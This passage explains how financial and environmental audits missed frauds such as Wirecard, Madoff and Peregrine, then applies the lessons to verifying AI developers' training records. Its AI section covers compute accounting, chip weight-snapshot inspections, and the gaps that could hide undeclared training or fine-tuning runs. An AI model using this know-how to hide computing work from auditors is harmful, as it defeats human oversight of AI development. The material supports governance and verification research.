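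A few days later, Wirecard's *Key aspects of the KPMG report on the independent special review* (2020) argued that contracts, invoices and balance confirmations had verified the revenue by the standards of an annual audit. EY had signed the accounts for those years. If Wirecard's description was accurate, an annual audit could accept a chain of documents that would not satisfy a determined investigator.

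BaFin now turned to Wirecard itself. On 29 April it opened an inquiry into the company's statements about KPMG's work, and on 2 June it filed a criminal complaint.

### The banks' replies and EY's earlier evidence

EY was still auditing the 2019 accounts. On 16 June 2020 it told Wirecard that, according to the banks, the confirmations for €1.9 billion were forgeries. Wirecard announced on 18 June that it could not publish its accounts, and four days later that the money probably did not exist. It filed for insolvency on 25 June. Michael Jaffé, the insolvency administrator, has since concluded that the €1.9 billion never existed, according to Abendzeitung's *Gericht sieht keine Entlastung für Ex-Wirecard-Chef Braun*. (Some recent reports put the missing sum at €1.7 billion.)

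Doubts about Wirecard had been published for more than five years, but after EY's message about the banks, the company took only six days to admit that the money probably did not exist. The banks had only compared the documents with their own records.

EY had relied on the trustee's confirmations for 2016 to 2018. KPMG found that the confirmed amounts exactly matched those in Wirecard's books, as they would if Wirecard had copied its entries from the confirmations. The *Financial Times* reported in June 2020 that during those years EY had not checked directly with OCBC, the Singapore bank where the trustee supposedly kept the money.

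EY had some reason to rely on the trustee. The accounts were supposedly in the trustee's name, so the bank might have refused to discuss them with Wirecard's auditor. A letter from a trustee, as an outside party, also looks like the independent evidence that auditing standards prefer. But Wirecard could not show KPMG any financial statements for the trustee or any sign that anyone had checked whether it was reliable. Evidence from the trustee would eventually have to support €1.9 billion, equal to about 70 percent of the cash Wirecard reported at the end of 2018.

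EY could have asked the trustee to authorise OCBC to reply, then written to the bank at an address EY had found itself. If Jaffé is right that the money never existed, an honest reply would have shown no such balance. A refusal would also have been useful, because EY could then have declined to accept so much cash on the trustee's word alone. KPMG's visit to the bank branch shows that talking to a helpful employee would not have been enough.

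Martin Wambach, an auditor whom the Bundestag's committee commissioned to review EY's work, found in 2021 that EY had missed signs of fraud and relied too much on assurances from Wirecard's managers. In April 2023 the German audit regulator, APAS, found that EY's German firm had breached its duties in auditing the 2016 to 2018 accounts. It fined the firm €500,000, barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and similar clients, and fined five individual auditors. EY has denied wrongdoing and blames a sophisticated international fraud, according to PYMNTS's *Wirecard’s Insolvency Manager Files Lawsuit Against EY in Germany*.

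### The trial and the claims against EY

Braun and two other former managers have been on trial in Munich since December 2022. Nobody in court disputes that there was a fraud worth billions, but they disagree about who committed it. Oliver Bellenhaus, who ran Wirecard's business in Dubai, has largely confirmed the prosecution's account and called the figures "synthetic fictions". The former chief accountant denies complicity.

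Braun also denies guilt. He says the partner business made real profits, and that Jan Marsalek, a board member who has been in hiding since 2020, stole them with Bellenhaus and others. Braun points out that he had invested most of his fortune in Wirecard's shares and says he would not have done so if he had known.

The judges have indicated that they do not believe Braun. In September 2026 Markus Födisch, the presiding judge, said the court had found no sign at all that the partner business existed or that the theft Braun alleges took place, according to finanzen.at's *Wirecard-Prozess* (2026). By mid-November no document had emerged that proved Braun's involvement beyond doubt, although his messages were missing from the phone he gave to prosecutors. The court plans to give its verdict on 14 January 2027, but Rhein-Zeitung's *Wirecard* warned that the date could be pushed back.

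About 50,000 shareholders lost €24 billion, according to Kurier's *Milliarden-Betrug bei Wirecard*. EY is the main target of their claims because it is solvent, while Braun and his co-defendants probably have little left to pay. Investors tried to include EY in a model case, a German procedure in which one claimant's case settles questions common to thousands of others. In February 2025 a Bavarian court ruled that the procedure covers only false information given to the market. Wirecard's managers had published the accounts, together with EY's audit opinion, so the procedure did not cover the claims against EY. The Federal Court of Justice upheld the ruling in October 2026, as the news agency dpa-AFX reported in *Wirecard-Skandal*.

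Investors can still sue EY separately. In *Anlegerklagen in Sachen Wirecard* (2026), the lead claimant's lawyers, Schirp Schmidt-Morsbach, welcomed the ruling because courts can now resume the suits they had put on hold. Investors who had only registered a claim have three months to file a suit. The lawyers also report that the court hinted EY would be liable only if it had harmed investors intentionally and immorally, not if it had merely been careless. They believe they can meet this test, but they have an interest in encouraging claimants. According to BR's *Wirecard-Musterverfahren*, EY maintains that investors have no valid claim against it in any form of proceedings.

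Jaffé also sued EY for €1.5 billion in late 2023, on behalf of Wirecard's creditors, for failing to detect the fraud.

### How strangers counted Luckin Coffee's customers

Luckin Coffee listed its shares in New York in May 2019 and was rapidly opening shops across China. Customers ordered through its app, and investors could see only the sales figures the company published.

On 31 January 2020 Muddy Waters, an American short-selling firm, circulated an anonymous 89-page report on Luckin. Muddy Waters said it found the report credible and had bet against Luckin's shares. The report's author had paid about 1,500 people, most of them part-time, to watch shops and record videos of the customers. They covered 981 full days of trading at 620 of Luckin's roughly 4,500 shops and collected more than 25,000 receipts.

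The team used the videos to estimate how many orders each shop handled, and the receipts to see how many items people bought and what they paid. The observed shops sold an average of 263 items a day. According to the report, Luckin's figures were at least 69 percent higher than this in the third quarter of 2019 and at least 88 percent higher in the fourth. The team also noticed that order numbers on receipts skipped ahead during the day, so an estimate of sales based on the last number would have included orders that nobody placed.

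Luckin denied the allegations. Citron Research, another American short seller, also rejected the report and said it was betting that the shares would rise. The sample could have been unrepresentative, and readers did not know who had chosen the shops. But the report explained its method, and a sceptical investor could have repeated part of it by spending a day outside a few shops.

On 2 April 2020, Luckin disclosed that its chief operating officer and several employees had apparently fabricated transactions. It estimated the false sales at about 2.2 billion yuan (roughly $310 million) over the last three quarters of 2019. The shares lost about 75% of their value that day. Luckin later paid a $180 million penalty to settle SEC charges, without admitting or denying them.

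Luckin's auditor, Ernst & Young Hua Ming, the Chinese member of the EY network, said it had found evidence of false transactions while auditing the 2019 accounts and had reported them to the audit committee, and that this had led the board to investigate. The anonymous report and the auditor could both have contributed to uncovering the fraud. The report raised a specific suspicion in public, while the auditor could examine contracts and payments that outsiders could not see. But the auditor finished this work after the report was published, when it already knew where to look. It had also not yet given an opinion on the 2019 accounts, so unlike Wirecard's auditor, it had no earlier approval of the false figures to defend.

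### What short sellers contribute

A short seller borrows shares, sells them and hopes to buy them back for less. Someone who borrows 1,000 shares and sells them at €40 each receives €40,000. If the price falls to €10, buying them back costs €10,000 and leaves a profit of €30,000 before fees. If the price rises to €160, the short seller loses €120,000. A short seller who has found a real fraud therefore has a strong reason to publish the evidence quickly and make it convincing.

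Short selling can pay for work that few other outsiders would fund. Hardly any newspaper, for example, would send 1,500 people to film coffee shops. Unlike an auditor, a short seller doesn't depend on the company for fees or cooperation, and can start with observations from outside the company's records.

But a short seller can also profit from a false report that frightens investors for a day, and can close the position before anyone has checked the report. Readers therefore have to judge the evidence separately from the motive. The Luckin report gave them counts and receipts that they could compare with new observations. Zatarra's charges were much broader and concerned conduct that few investors could observe.

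Short sellers can also lose money even when they are right. Wirecard joined the DAX, the index of Germany's largest listed companies, in September 2018, when its shares cost several times what they had at the time of the Zatarra report. Anyone who had held a short position since that report would have had huge losses by then, almost two years before the company failed. Short sellers also face lawsuits from the companies they accuse. In Germany they faced a criminal complaint as well, and BaFin's ban prevented others from taking new short positions just as the *Financial Times* was publishing its strongest evidence.

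They also need shares that they can borrow and sell. Nobody could have bet against Theranos this way, because it was privately held.

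## 2008–2026: Why routine audits missed fraud, and what has helped

The table compares the six cases covered so far. The years run from the first known false record until the falsehood became public, except for Theranos, where they start when its service opened in 2013.

| Company | What was false | Who first suspected | Who had proof | Who forced action | Years until exposure | What the auditor or inspector had relied on |
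|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron | Debts left off the balance sheet | The treasurer internally, a journalist publicly | Enron, in its own files | Reporters and the SEC, after investments failed | About 4 | Loan papers without the collateral letter, by Andersen's account |
| WorldCom | Running costs recorded as assets | Internal auditors | Internal auditors | Internal auditors, through the board's audit committee | About 3 | Managers' controls and steady-looking figures |
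| Theranos | How it tested blood, and how well | Laboratory staff | The laboratory, in its quality-control data | Federal inspectors, after press reports | About 2 | Proficiency tests run on other makers' machines |
| Volkswagen | Emissions in normal driving | University engineers | Volkswagen | Californian and federal regulators | About 6 | A laboratory test with a fixed schedule |
| Wirecard | €1.9 billion of cash | A journalist | The banks | EY, once the banks had replied | At least 4 | Letters from a trustee |
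| Luckin Coffee | Sales | The author of an anonymous report | Luckin and its auditor | Luckin's board | About 1 | Nothing yet, as the auditor had given no opinion on the false figures |

No external auditor or official inspector appears in the column for first suspicion, though it is unclear when Luckin's auditor first had doubts. These are famous failures, however, so the table cannot show how often audits fail. There are five main explanations for why these checks did:

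- The auditor relied on evidence that came from the company.
- The checks started from the company's record, so they could not reveal what was missing from it.
- The company chose and paid the auditor.
- The audit promised only reasonable assurance.
- The auditors deferred to managers or lacked expertise.

Several of these factors usually apply at once, so the six cases cannot show how much each one matters. Two other frauds and a field experiment in India make it easier to separate their effects.

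### Madoff's trades and the missing outside check

Bernard Madoff ran a well-known share-trading firm in New York and managed money for investors. In December 2008 he confessed that the investment business was a Ponzi scheme, in which the manager pays earlier investors with money from later ones and invents the profits. ABA Journal put the size of the fraud at $65 billion. The SEC had examined Madoff several times and missed the fraud. He did not choose or pay its staff, so a commercial conflict of interest cannot explain the failure.

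*Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (Kotz, 2009), given to a Senate committee by the SEC's inspector general, states that the agency had received six substantive complaints about Madoff since 1992 and knew of two 2001 articles that questioned his unusually steady returns. The most detailed complaint reached the SEC in three versions, in 2000, 2001 and 2005. The 2005 version listed about 30 warning signs and called a Ponzi scheme "highly likely".

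Some warnings needed no inside information. In 2004 SEC examiners came across emails from another investment firm, whose staff had used public information to check their own investment with Madoff. He claimed to trade large numbers of options, which are contracts to buy or sell shares at a set price. The staff reasoned that he could not be trading them on an exchange, because the exchange's total volume was too small. If he was trading them privately, someone had to take the other side of each contract, and the staff could not think of anyone who would take on so many. They concluded that he must be misrepresenting his trading.

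Kotz's outside consultants said the most important step in examining a possible Ponzi scheme is to verify the trades with an independent third party. The SEC conducted three examinations and two investigations connected with Madoff's investment business but never completed this step, although its staff came close several times.

| When | Source outside Madoff's firm | What the SEC's staff did |
|---|---|---|
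| 1992 | The Depository Trust Company (DTC), a clearing agency for share trades | Obtained DTC's records from Madoff instead of from DTC |
| 2004–2005 | The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), which held trading data | Drafted a request but did not send it, saying the data would take too long to review |
| 2004–2005 | The institution that Madoff said cleared his trades | Asked about certain trades, heard that there had been no activity, and did not follow up |
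| From 2006 | NASD again | Asked about options on a particular date, heard that there were none, and stopped |
| From 2006 | European firms that Madoff said were on the other side of his trades | Drafted a letter but decided not to send it |

An expert hired by Kotz's office believed the NASD data would have been enough to reveal the scheme. The expert had the benefit of hindsight, but Madoff also expected to be caught when he gave investigators his DTC account number in 2006. He assumed they would call DTC on Monday morning, but the SEC never checked. "I thought it was the end, game over," he later told the inspector general's office, according to ABA Journal.

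SEC staff had their most obvious opportunity to uncover Madoff's fraud in 1992, when they suspected one of his associates of running a Ponzi scheme. The SEC made sure that the associate's customers got their money back, but the repayments were not evidence that Madoff had earned the money. According to Kotz, the SEC seems not to have considered that Madoff might have taken it from his other clients.

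These examinations may have been worse than having no examinations. Kotz found that Madoff mentioned them to potential clients and that they reassured hesitant investors. Meanwhile, private firms with no power to demand documents looked at the same warning signs and decided not to invest.

### How Peregrine intercepted its bank confirmations

Peregrine Financial Group was an Iowa broker for futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something later at a price agreed now. A futures broker must keep its customers' deposits separate from its own money. Russell Wasendorf, Peregrine's owner and chairman, stole customers' deposits and forged U.S. Bank statements to hide the theft. In a signed statement quoted in InvestmentNews' *Peregrine chief Wasendorf lied to regulators, U.S. charges*, he wrote that the forgeries had begun nearly 20 years earlier. The government's complaint said only that the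 shortfall began no later than February 2010.

Unlike the SEC's staff in the Madoff case, both of Peregrine's outside checkers sent letters they believed were going to a bank. According to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC, 2013), which regulates American futures markets, Peregrine's auditor, Jeannie Veraja-Snelling, let the firm's accounting staff prepare the confirmation request and the envelope. She posted it herself, but the address was a post office box that Wasendorf secretly controlled. He filled in the false balance, forged a bank employee's signature and sent the form back.

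The National Futures Association (NFA), the industry body that supervised Peregrine, made a similar mistake. In *Testimony of Daniel J. Roth* (2012), its president said that the NFA had taken the address from what appeared to be a letter from the bank. The address was a post office box, which was not suspicious in itself because banks often use them for confirmation requests. Wasendorf also forged deposit slips, cashier's cheques and printouts of online balances, so examiners who compared documents would have found that they agreed.

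In June 2012 the NFA began another examination and told Peregrine that it would now request confirmations electronically, straight from the bank, without relying on Peregrine for the address. This required Wasendorf's authorisation. He resisted, and the NFA grew suspicious, according to an unnamed source in Fox Business' *Wasendorf Forged Bank Docs for Years to Cover Up Missing Funds*. Wasendorf gave the authorisation on Sunday 8 July and attempted suicide the next day, leaving his signed confession.

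The fraud came to light without a balance from the electronic system. On the Monday, the NFA told Peregrine's staff to go to the bank and put its manager on a conference call. Peregrine had reported about $380 million of customers' money, just over half of it at U.S. Bank. The manager said the account held about $5 million and the confirmations from 2010 and 2011 had also been false. A court later sentenced Wasendorf to 50 years in prison.

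At Peregrine, as at Wirecard, forged documents went undetected for years, then were exposed within days of a direct reply from a bank. This is good evidence that the source of a document matters more than the number of documents. Examiners do catch some forgeries. Roth said that NFA staff had identified forged bank documents in several other cases, though Peregrine's were unusually elaborate.

The NFA proposed a rule that August to go beyond yearly confirmations. Brokers would give their supervisor online access to view customers' bank balances at any time, so it wouldn't have to ask the broker or the bank first. The NFA would compare these balances with the brokers' daily reports and investigate large differences, which should catch a false balance quickly.

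### Inexperience and deference

Kotz described the SEC teams in the Madoff examinations as relatively inexperienced. In 2004 and 2005 they concentrated on front-running, an offence in which a broker trades for himself just before filling a customer's order. Front-running would have earned Madoff real profits, so the teams were investigating how he made money rather than whether he had made any. They caught him in contradictions, asked him to explain, and accepted answers that Kotz considered implausible.

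Two SEC offices were examining Madoff at the same time without knowing about each other. Madoff told one team that the other already had the information it wanted. The 1992 examiners had also known of his standing in the industry, according to the full report by the SEC Office of Inspector General. Kotz found no evidence that financial or personal connections affected the staff's work. They may have deferred to Madoff simply because he was eminent and they were unsure of themselves.

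Peregrine's examiners had similar weaknesses. An independent review commissioned by the NFA, quoted in RCM Alternatives' *PFGBest Update* (2013), found that 18 of the 23 staff who had examined Peregrine between 1995 and 2012 were fresh out of college. One interviewee called the audits "essentially a paper exercise". Veraja-Snelling worked alone, and the CFTC found that she lacked the expertise to audit a futures broker. She did not discover that Wasendorf had sole control of the customers' account. The CFTC permanently barred her from practising before it.

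The National Futures Association (2013) accepted all 21 of the review's recommendations, which covered hiring, training and supervision. Better training might have led an examiner to question the post office box. But asking the bank manager for the balance required little expertise, and sending the confirmation by a different route would have protected even a junior examiner from that forgery.

Expertise mattered more in the Madoff case. His examiners received two outside replies that should have raised serious doubts about his trading, but did not recognise their importance. An independent source helps only if somebody understands the information it provides and is willing to act on it.

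### How many of the frauds were omissions

Auditors who start from a company's record can miss what it omits, but this explains only some of the frauds they missed. It fits Enron well, since the auditor said it had never seen the letter about the collateral, and Volkswagen partly, since the company told regulators nothing about its second set of engine settings. But WorldCom, Wirecard, Luckin, Madoff and Peregrine all recorded things that did not exist, so an auditor could have started from the false entry and looked for outside evidence that it was true. In these five cases, the quality of the evidence was a bigger problem than starting from the record.

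Omissions are probably underrepresented in famous cases, because a missing letter may never come to light, while one telephone call can expose a false bank balance. Alleged omissions were common in Dyck and colleagues' broader study of large American companies.

Fabricating a record can also require leaving something out. Peregrine's forged statements, for example, had to omit the money Wasendorf had taken. A complete list of payments from U.S. Bank would have shown that the reported balance was false and that the statements left out his withdrawals.

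### The Gujarat experiment on choosing and paying auditors

In most systems, companies choose and pay their auditors, so it is hard to know how audits would differ if they did not. Andersen's large fees from Enron gave it a reason to avoid conflict, and Dyck and colleagues found that auditors who exposed fraud often lost the client. Neither fact shows that payment changed an auditor's opinion. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides much stronger evidence, although it tested pollution audits, not financial ones.

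Since 1996 Gujarat has required certain highly polluting factories to hire a private firm for a yearly environmental audit. The auditors visit three times a year, measure pollutants in waste water and chimney gases, and send the results to the state regulator. Under the existing safeguards, a firm could audit the same factory for no more than three years in a row and could lose its certificate for a false report.

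Audit prices suggested that these safeguards were not working. Factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of factory, cost roughly 40,000 rupees. So some auditors were apparently skipping some of the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator in 2009 and 2010. They took 473 factories and randomly placed about half of them under new rules:

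1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that re-checks could happen, but the visits were unannounced.
4. In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the more accurate half 52,500.

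To score accuracy, the researchers subtracted the re-check from the auditor's reading and divided the difference by the standard deviation of the re-checks, a measure of how widely they varied. For example, if an auditor reports 100 units of a pollutant, the re-check finds 180, and the standard deviation is 80, the score is −1, meaning the auditor understated the pollution by one standard deviation. The researchers then averaged the scores across pollutants.

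The other factories continued to choose and pay their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the researchers re-checked a sample of these factories too, without warning the auditors that they might. The re-checks showed that 59 percent of the factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in chimney gas, but the auditors had reported that only 7 percent did.

Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' particle readings were between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with 19 percent of the re-checks. The auditors had probably chosen figures that would pass without looking too good.

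The next table shows the approximate share of readings within the legal limit for all pollutants, calculated from the estimates by Duflo and colleagues.

| System | According to auditors | According to re-checks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory chooses and pays | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| New rules | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 percent, but auditors still reported too many readings just under the limit.

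The researchers also compared the same audit firms under both systems, to check whether the new rules had simply attracted better auditors. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading was within the limit under the new rules. Lack of skill cannot explain the difference, because the firms had the same skills in both cases. Comparing these firms' readings with re-checks gave a similar result, but a less certain one because there were far fewer readings to compare.

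About six months after the last audits, factories under the new rules also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which risked the harshest penalties because the regulator reserved those for readings far above the limit. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance.

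The exact size of the fall in pollution is uncertain. Several factories outside the new system had extremely high readings, and limiting the influence of the top 1 percent of readings reduced the estimate to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues believed the high readings were genuine because those factories had a history of violations.

The experiment cannot show which change mattered most, because the researchers introduced the new rules together. Duflo and colleagues expected the parts to depend on one another. A higher fee alone would not stop a factory from bribing its auditor, for instance, and re-checks alone would leave auditors competing for clients by being lenient. The accuracy payments may have had an effect of their own, since reported pollution under the new rules jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the payments began, but other things might have changed at the same time.

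The new rules also did little about missing reports. In both groups, roughly 30 percent of factories submitted no audit in a typical year. Some had closed or said the rules did not apply to them, while others risked a penalty.

Duflo and colleagues warned that the results might not apply to other industries or countries. A second engineer can check a chimney reading by measuring again a few days later. Somebody else can also independently check a bank balance or a stock of goods, but a second accountant cannot measure a future loss on a loan. The experiment shows that how auditors are hired and paid can strongly affect their reports, and that limiting how long they serve a client may not be enough. But the examiners who missed the Madoff and Peregrine frauds were not hired by those firms, so ending clients' control over hiring would not solve every problem.

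### What an audit promises to find

Auditors accused of missing a fraud often point out that they promise only reasonable assurance. This is a fair answer to someone who expects a guarantee, but it does not excuse weak work. The IAASB states in its revised fraud standard that the limits of an audit do not justify accepting less than persuasive evidence.

The German audit regulator concluded that EY had breached its duties at Wirecard, and the CFTC found that Veraja-Snelling had not followed accepted auditing standards. Neither auditor would have had to promise more than reasonable assurance to meet these existing duties.

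The limited mandate better explains Theranos and Volkswagen, where a financial auditor or an emissions tester could have done exactly what the rules required and still missed the most important fact.

### The auditors' defence

Auditors can reply that most of their successes are invisible, because they deter some frauds and correct errors before anyone else sees the accounts. They also sometimes refuse to sign, as EY eventually did with Wirecard's 2019 accounts.

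The Gujarat experiment supports the claim about deterrence, since factories reduced pollution when they faced more reliable audits. It also suggests that deterrence depends on the quality of the audit. Before the experiment, regulators, auditors and factories all told the researchers that the existing system produced unreliable information. Audits had little deterrent effect on a factory that could buy a favourable report.

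Cost is another serious argument against more thorough audits. KPMG spent about six months on its special investigation of Wirecard and still could not say whether the disputed revenue was real. Dyck and colleagues estimated that about one in ten large companies commits securities fraud in a given year. If that is right, investigating every company this way would mean spending most of the money on companies that were not committing fraud. In Gujarat, the fixed fee for a more reliable audit was nearly twice the usual price, not including re-checks.

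Some useful checks are inexpensive. The SEC could have written to DTC, and the NFA needed one conference call to learn Peregrine's real balance. After the Peregrine fraud, the NFA expected to electronically confirm the customer bank accounts of all its member brokers within about a week. Checks like these can cover every company, and full investigations can focus on companies whose records disagree with what outside sources report.

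An examiner who doubts an eminent client also has to spend time on questions that usually have innocent answers, and may upset people who have done nothing wrong. Kotz's office considered recommending that SEC managers openly support examiners who wanted to contact a firm's customers. It also considered recommending that examiners be required to verify a sample of trades or balances with independent parties whenever an examination involved specific allegations of fraud.

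### What the current standards require

The PCAOB adopted AS 2310, the American standard on confirmations, in September 2023, and the SEC approved it that December. It took effect in June 2025 and replaced rules that were more than 30 years old.

AS 2310 still requires auditors to confirm money that customers owe, and now also requires them to check cash held by third parties (CPA Practice Advisor, 2023). According to the SEC, auditors may have to use other procedures if confirmation does not produce reliable evidence.

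These rules address the weakness Wasendorf exploited, if the auditor controls the request and checks where it is going. They are less certain to stop a scheme like Wirecard's, because an auditor might still accept a trustee's letter as outside evidence without writing to the bank.

Confirmation can also help auditors find omissions. The PCAOB's *Statement in Support of Adoption of New AS 2310, The Auditor’s Use* lists completeness among the claims that a well-designed confirmation can test. However, an auditor who asks only for the balance of one account will probably learn only that balance.

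The IAASB's revised fraud standard, ISA 240, does not take effect until 15 December 2026, so a company whose financial year follows the calendar will first be audited under it for 2027. The British version takes effect on the same date, according to *ISA (UK) 240* from the FRC, the UK's audit regulator.

The revised ISA 240 makes several demands that bear on the failures described above:

- Auditors must stay alert to signs of fraud throughout the audit.
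- If something makes them think that a document may be false, or that somebody has changed its terms without telling them, they must investigate.
- When managers and employees give inconsistent answers, auditors must find out why.
- The partner in charge must make sure that the team has enough time and the right specialist skills.
- Auditors must look back at how managers' earlier estimates turned out, which may reveal a habit of optimism.

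Auditors must also take a new "stand-back" step before they finish, reassessing the risks of fraud and deciding whether they have enough evidence, according to a summary by ICAP, the Pakistani accountants' institute. The IAASB (2025) has added clearer rules for responding to suspected fraud, and more disclosure about fraud in the audit reports of publicly traded companies.

If these rules had applied to the SEC's examinations, examiners would have found it harder to accept Madoff's contradictory answers. The rules would help less against a forgery that raises no suspicion. The partner also decides which specialist skills a team needs, so an audit can go ahead without an expert in forgery.

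The main changes in Gujarat were random assignment of auditors, payment from a central fund and routine re-checks by a second team. ISA 240 introduces none of these. AS 2310 does not require an auditor to write to every bank where a company might have an account. An auditor can comply with both standards and never contact a lender missing from the company's files.

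## 2023–2026: How a training run missing from the record could be detected

An auditor looking for a loan missing from a company's accounts can ask the bank, which keeps its own record. But a developer that owns its chips may hold every document about a training run. The run still occupies chips, uses electricity and produces files. Researchers have proposed several ways to compare these traces with the *run register*, the developer's list of all its training runs. Most of these methods are still designs or small experiments.

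### Four omissions and the traces they leave

Four things in particular could be missing from the account a developer gives of removing dangerous knowledge:

- A large initial training run. The developer removes the knowledge from one model but has trained another on thousands of chips and never listed it.
- A discarded removal attempt. The developer tried to remove the knowledge, disliked the result and started again.
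- A skipped removal step. The plan called for a further round of training or testing that nobody carried out.
- A later fine-tuning run. The removal worked, but more training afterwards brought some of the knowledge back.

Each would leave different evidence outside the removal record. Two of the most useful sources are the scheduler, which assigns jobs to chips and can log when each job ran, and checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model's weights.

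| Omission | Computing records | Stored files | Bills and staff messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large initial run | Weeks of scheduler entries, chip time and high power use | Many large checkpoints, training data | A large cloud bill if the chips were rented, messages among many staff |
| Discarded attempt | A short scheduler entry, some chip time | A checkpoint and test results, unless somebody deleted them | Messages comparing the attempts |
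| Skipped step | No job at the time the step should have run | No checkpoint or test result from the step | Messages about deadlines or changes of plan |
| Later fine-tuning run | A scheduler entry dated after the removal | Released weights that differ from the cleaned checkpoint | Requests to improve the model, messages about the new version |

A discarded attempt changes the meaning of a successful one, even though nobody uses the discarded model. Suppose a removal method does not work, but the final test is so unreliable that each attempt has a 10 percent chance of passing. A developer that tries six times has about a 47 percent chance of at least one pass (1 − 0.9⁶). If the record shows only the pass, a reader will think the chance of getting it by luck was 10 percent.

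A skipped step is the easiest of the four to catch if it is recorded as done, because the auditor can ask for its files. If the step is left out of the record, the auditor needs the original plan to notice it is missing.

To detect later fine-tuning, the auditor can compare *hashes*, which are short codes computed from files. Changing even one weight produces a different hash, so if the released model's hash differs from that of the checkpoint tested after the removal, somebody has changed the weights. The developer may have done so for an innocent reason, such as compressing the model to make it cheaper to run, so the auditor would still have to ask what happened.

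The value of these traces depends on who holds them. A developer with its own data centre controls its scheduler logs and could delete an entry from both the log and the register. A cloud company's bill is better evidence if the auditor gets it directly from the cloud company, as Peregrine's supervisor eventually did with the bank, but the auditor has to know which companies to ask. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) confirms that cloud companies already collect the main data needed for this kind of monitoring. Software can recognise AI training from this data, but less accurately when a developer spreads a run across several providers.

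### Compute accounting, with an example

*Compute accounting* compares the computing time a developer's chips delivered with the time its declared work used. Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips that it uses only for training. Over 30 days they provide 7.2 million chip-hours (10,000 × 30 × 24). The runs in the register account for 6.9 million. The remaining 300,000, or 4.2 percent, are unexplained.

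A gap like this could have innocent causes, since chips break down, sit idle between jobs or repeat work after a crash. But it could also contain a missing run, and its size limits how large that run could be. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, would take about 87,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H100 chips running at full speed, according to figures in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023). Three such runs would fit in the gap, but a run for PaLM, a larger Google model from 2022, would not, because it would need about 710,000 chip-hours.

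A fine-tuning run on 64 chips for 12 hours uses 768 chip-hours, about 0.01 percent of the total. Almost 400 runs of this size would fit in the gap, so the monthly totals would look the same with or without one. Yet a run this small might be enough to restore dangerous knowledge.

More detailed records would make the fine-tuning run easier to see. In a log of each chip's activity, it would appear as 64 chips that were busy for the same 12 hours, with no matching entry in the register. But the auditor would need a log that the developer could not alter.

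The calculation also depends on the chip count and the recorded run times being right. The true total is above 7.2 million if the developer has chips the auditor does not know about, and the true gap is larger than 300,000 if a listed run took less time than the register shows. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, expects that totals alone will not be enough to catch covert training, and wants evidence of each separate piece of work. Brundage and colleagues think compute accounting is technically hard to do well, and that auditors will probably have to trust developers' figures at the lower levels of assurance.

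### Which computing work a developer should count

An auditor cannot call a run missing unless a rule requires it to be in the record. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposed seven principles for laws that impose duties on a developer once the cost or computing power used to develop a model exceeds a threshold. The most important principle for detecting missing runs is to count everything the developer used while making the model, including versions it trained and abandoned. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had recommended leaving out discarded branches.

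Casper and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, as an example of narrow counting. Its developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million. That figure excluded the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, another model whose abilities the developer had passed on to V3.

Under the rule on discarded branches, a failed removal attempt would count toward the total. But another principle lets developers exclude work they do only to reduce risks to society, so that the rules don't discourage it, and knowledge removal could qualify. A further principle requires an itemised report justifying each exclusion, so an attempt excluded from the total could still appear there. The exclusion itself would do little harm, but omitting the attempt from the report as well would hide how often the method had failed.

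These principles would settle arguments about what an honest developer should list, but they give an auditor no independent evidence that the list is complete.

### Shavit's weight snapshots and chip inspections

Shavit's scheme would collect that evidence from the chips. It is meant for large training runs and has five main steps:

1. At random moments, built-in software on each chip saves a copy of the part of the model in its memory and records a hash of it.
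2. The developer keeps a transcript of every run, consisting of the training data, the settings and intermediate checkpoints.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random, check that nobody has tampered with them, and collect the hashes.
4. For each hash, the developer must produce the matching weights and a transcript of the run that created them. The inspectors then test whether that transcript would really have led to those weights.
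5. Governments track chips from the factory onwards, so that a developer cannot keep some of them off the inspectors' list.

The scheme tests whether the developer's record is complete, because it starts from the chip. If an inspector finds a hash on a chip and the developer has no matching transcript, a run is missing from the record. The scheme would not reveal a skipped step, because work that no chip did would leave no hash.

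The number of inspections depends on how many chips the hidden run used. Suppose a developer owns 1,000 chips and uses ten of them for a year to train a model the size of GPT-3. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, a chip that works on the run for a month has a 95 percent chance of saving at least one. A random inspection therefore has about a 0.95 percent chance of finding evidence (10/1,000 × 0.95). The chance of at least one success in *s* inspections is:

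*1 − (1 − 0.0095)ˢ*

The chance of detection reaches 90 percent at about 243 inspections a year. For a run that needed 314 of the 1,000 chips, seven inspections would be enough. Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could check the world's supply of AI chips for runs of that larger size, fewer than the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

Some of the parts were already available in 2023. Chips could check that their built-in software was genuine, and Nvidia had used a similar feature to limit cryptocurrency mining on its graphics chips. The snapshot software and the system of inspections were still only proposals. Shavit listed several problems researchers would have to solve, including how to recognise a fake transcript and how to tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. Hundreds of thousands of chips were already in use,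 many without the necessary security features.

### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) looks at how governments could check each other's use of thousands of chips over several months. It divides the inspector's task into confirming that declared work is what the developer says it is and confirming that there is no undeclared work, in either known or hidden data centres.

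They proposed six layers of verification, which are largely independent of one another. The table gives their assessment of each.

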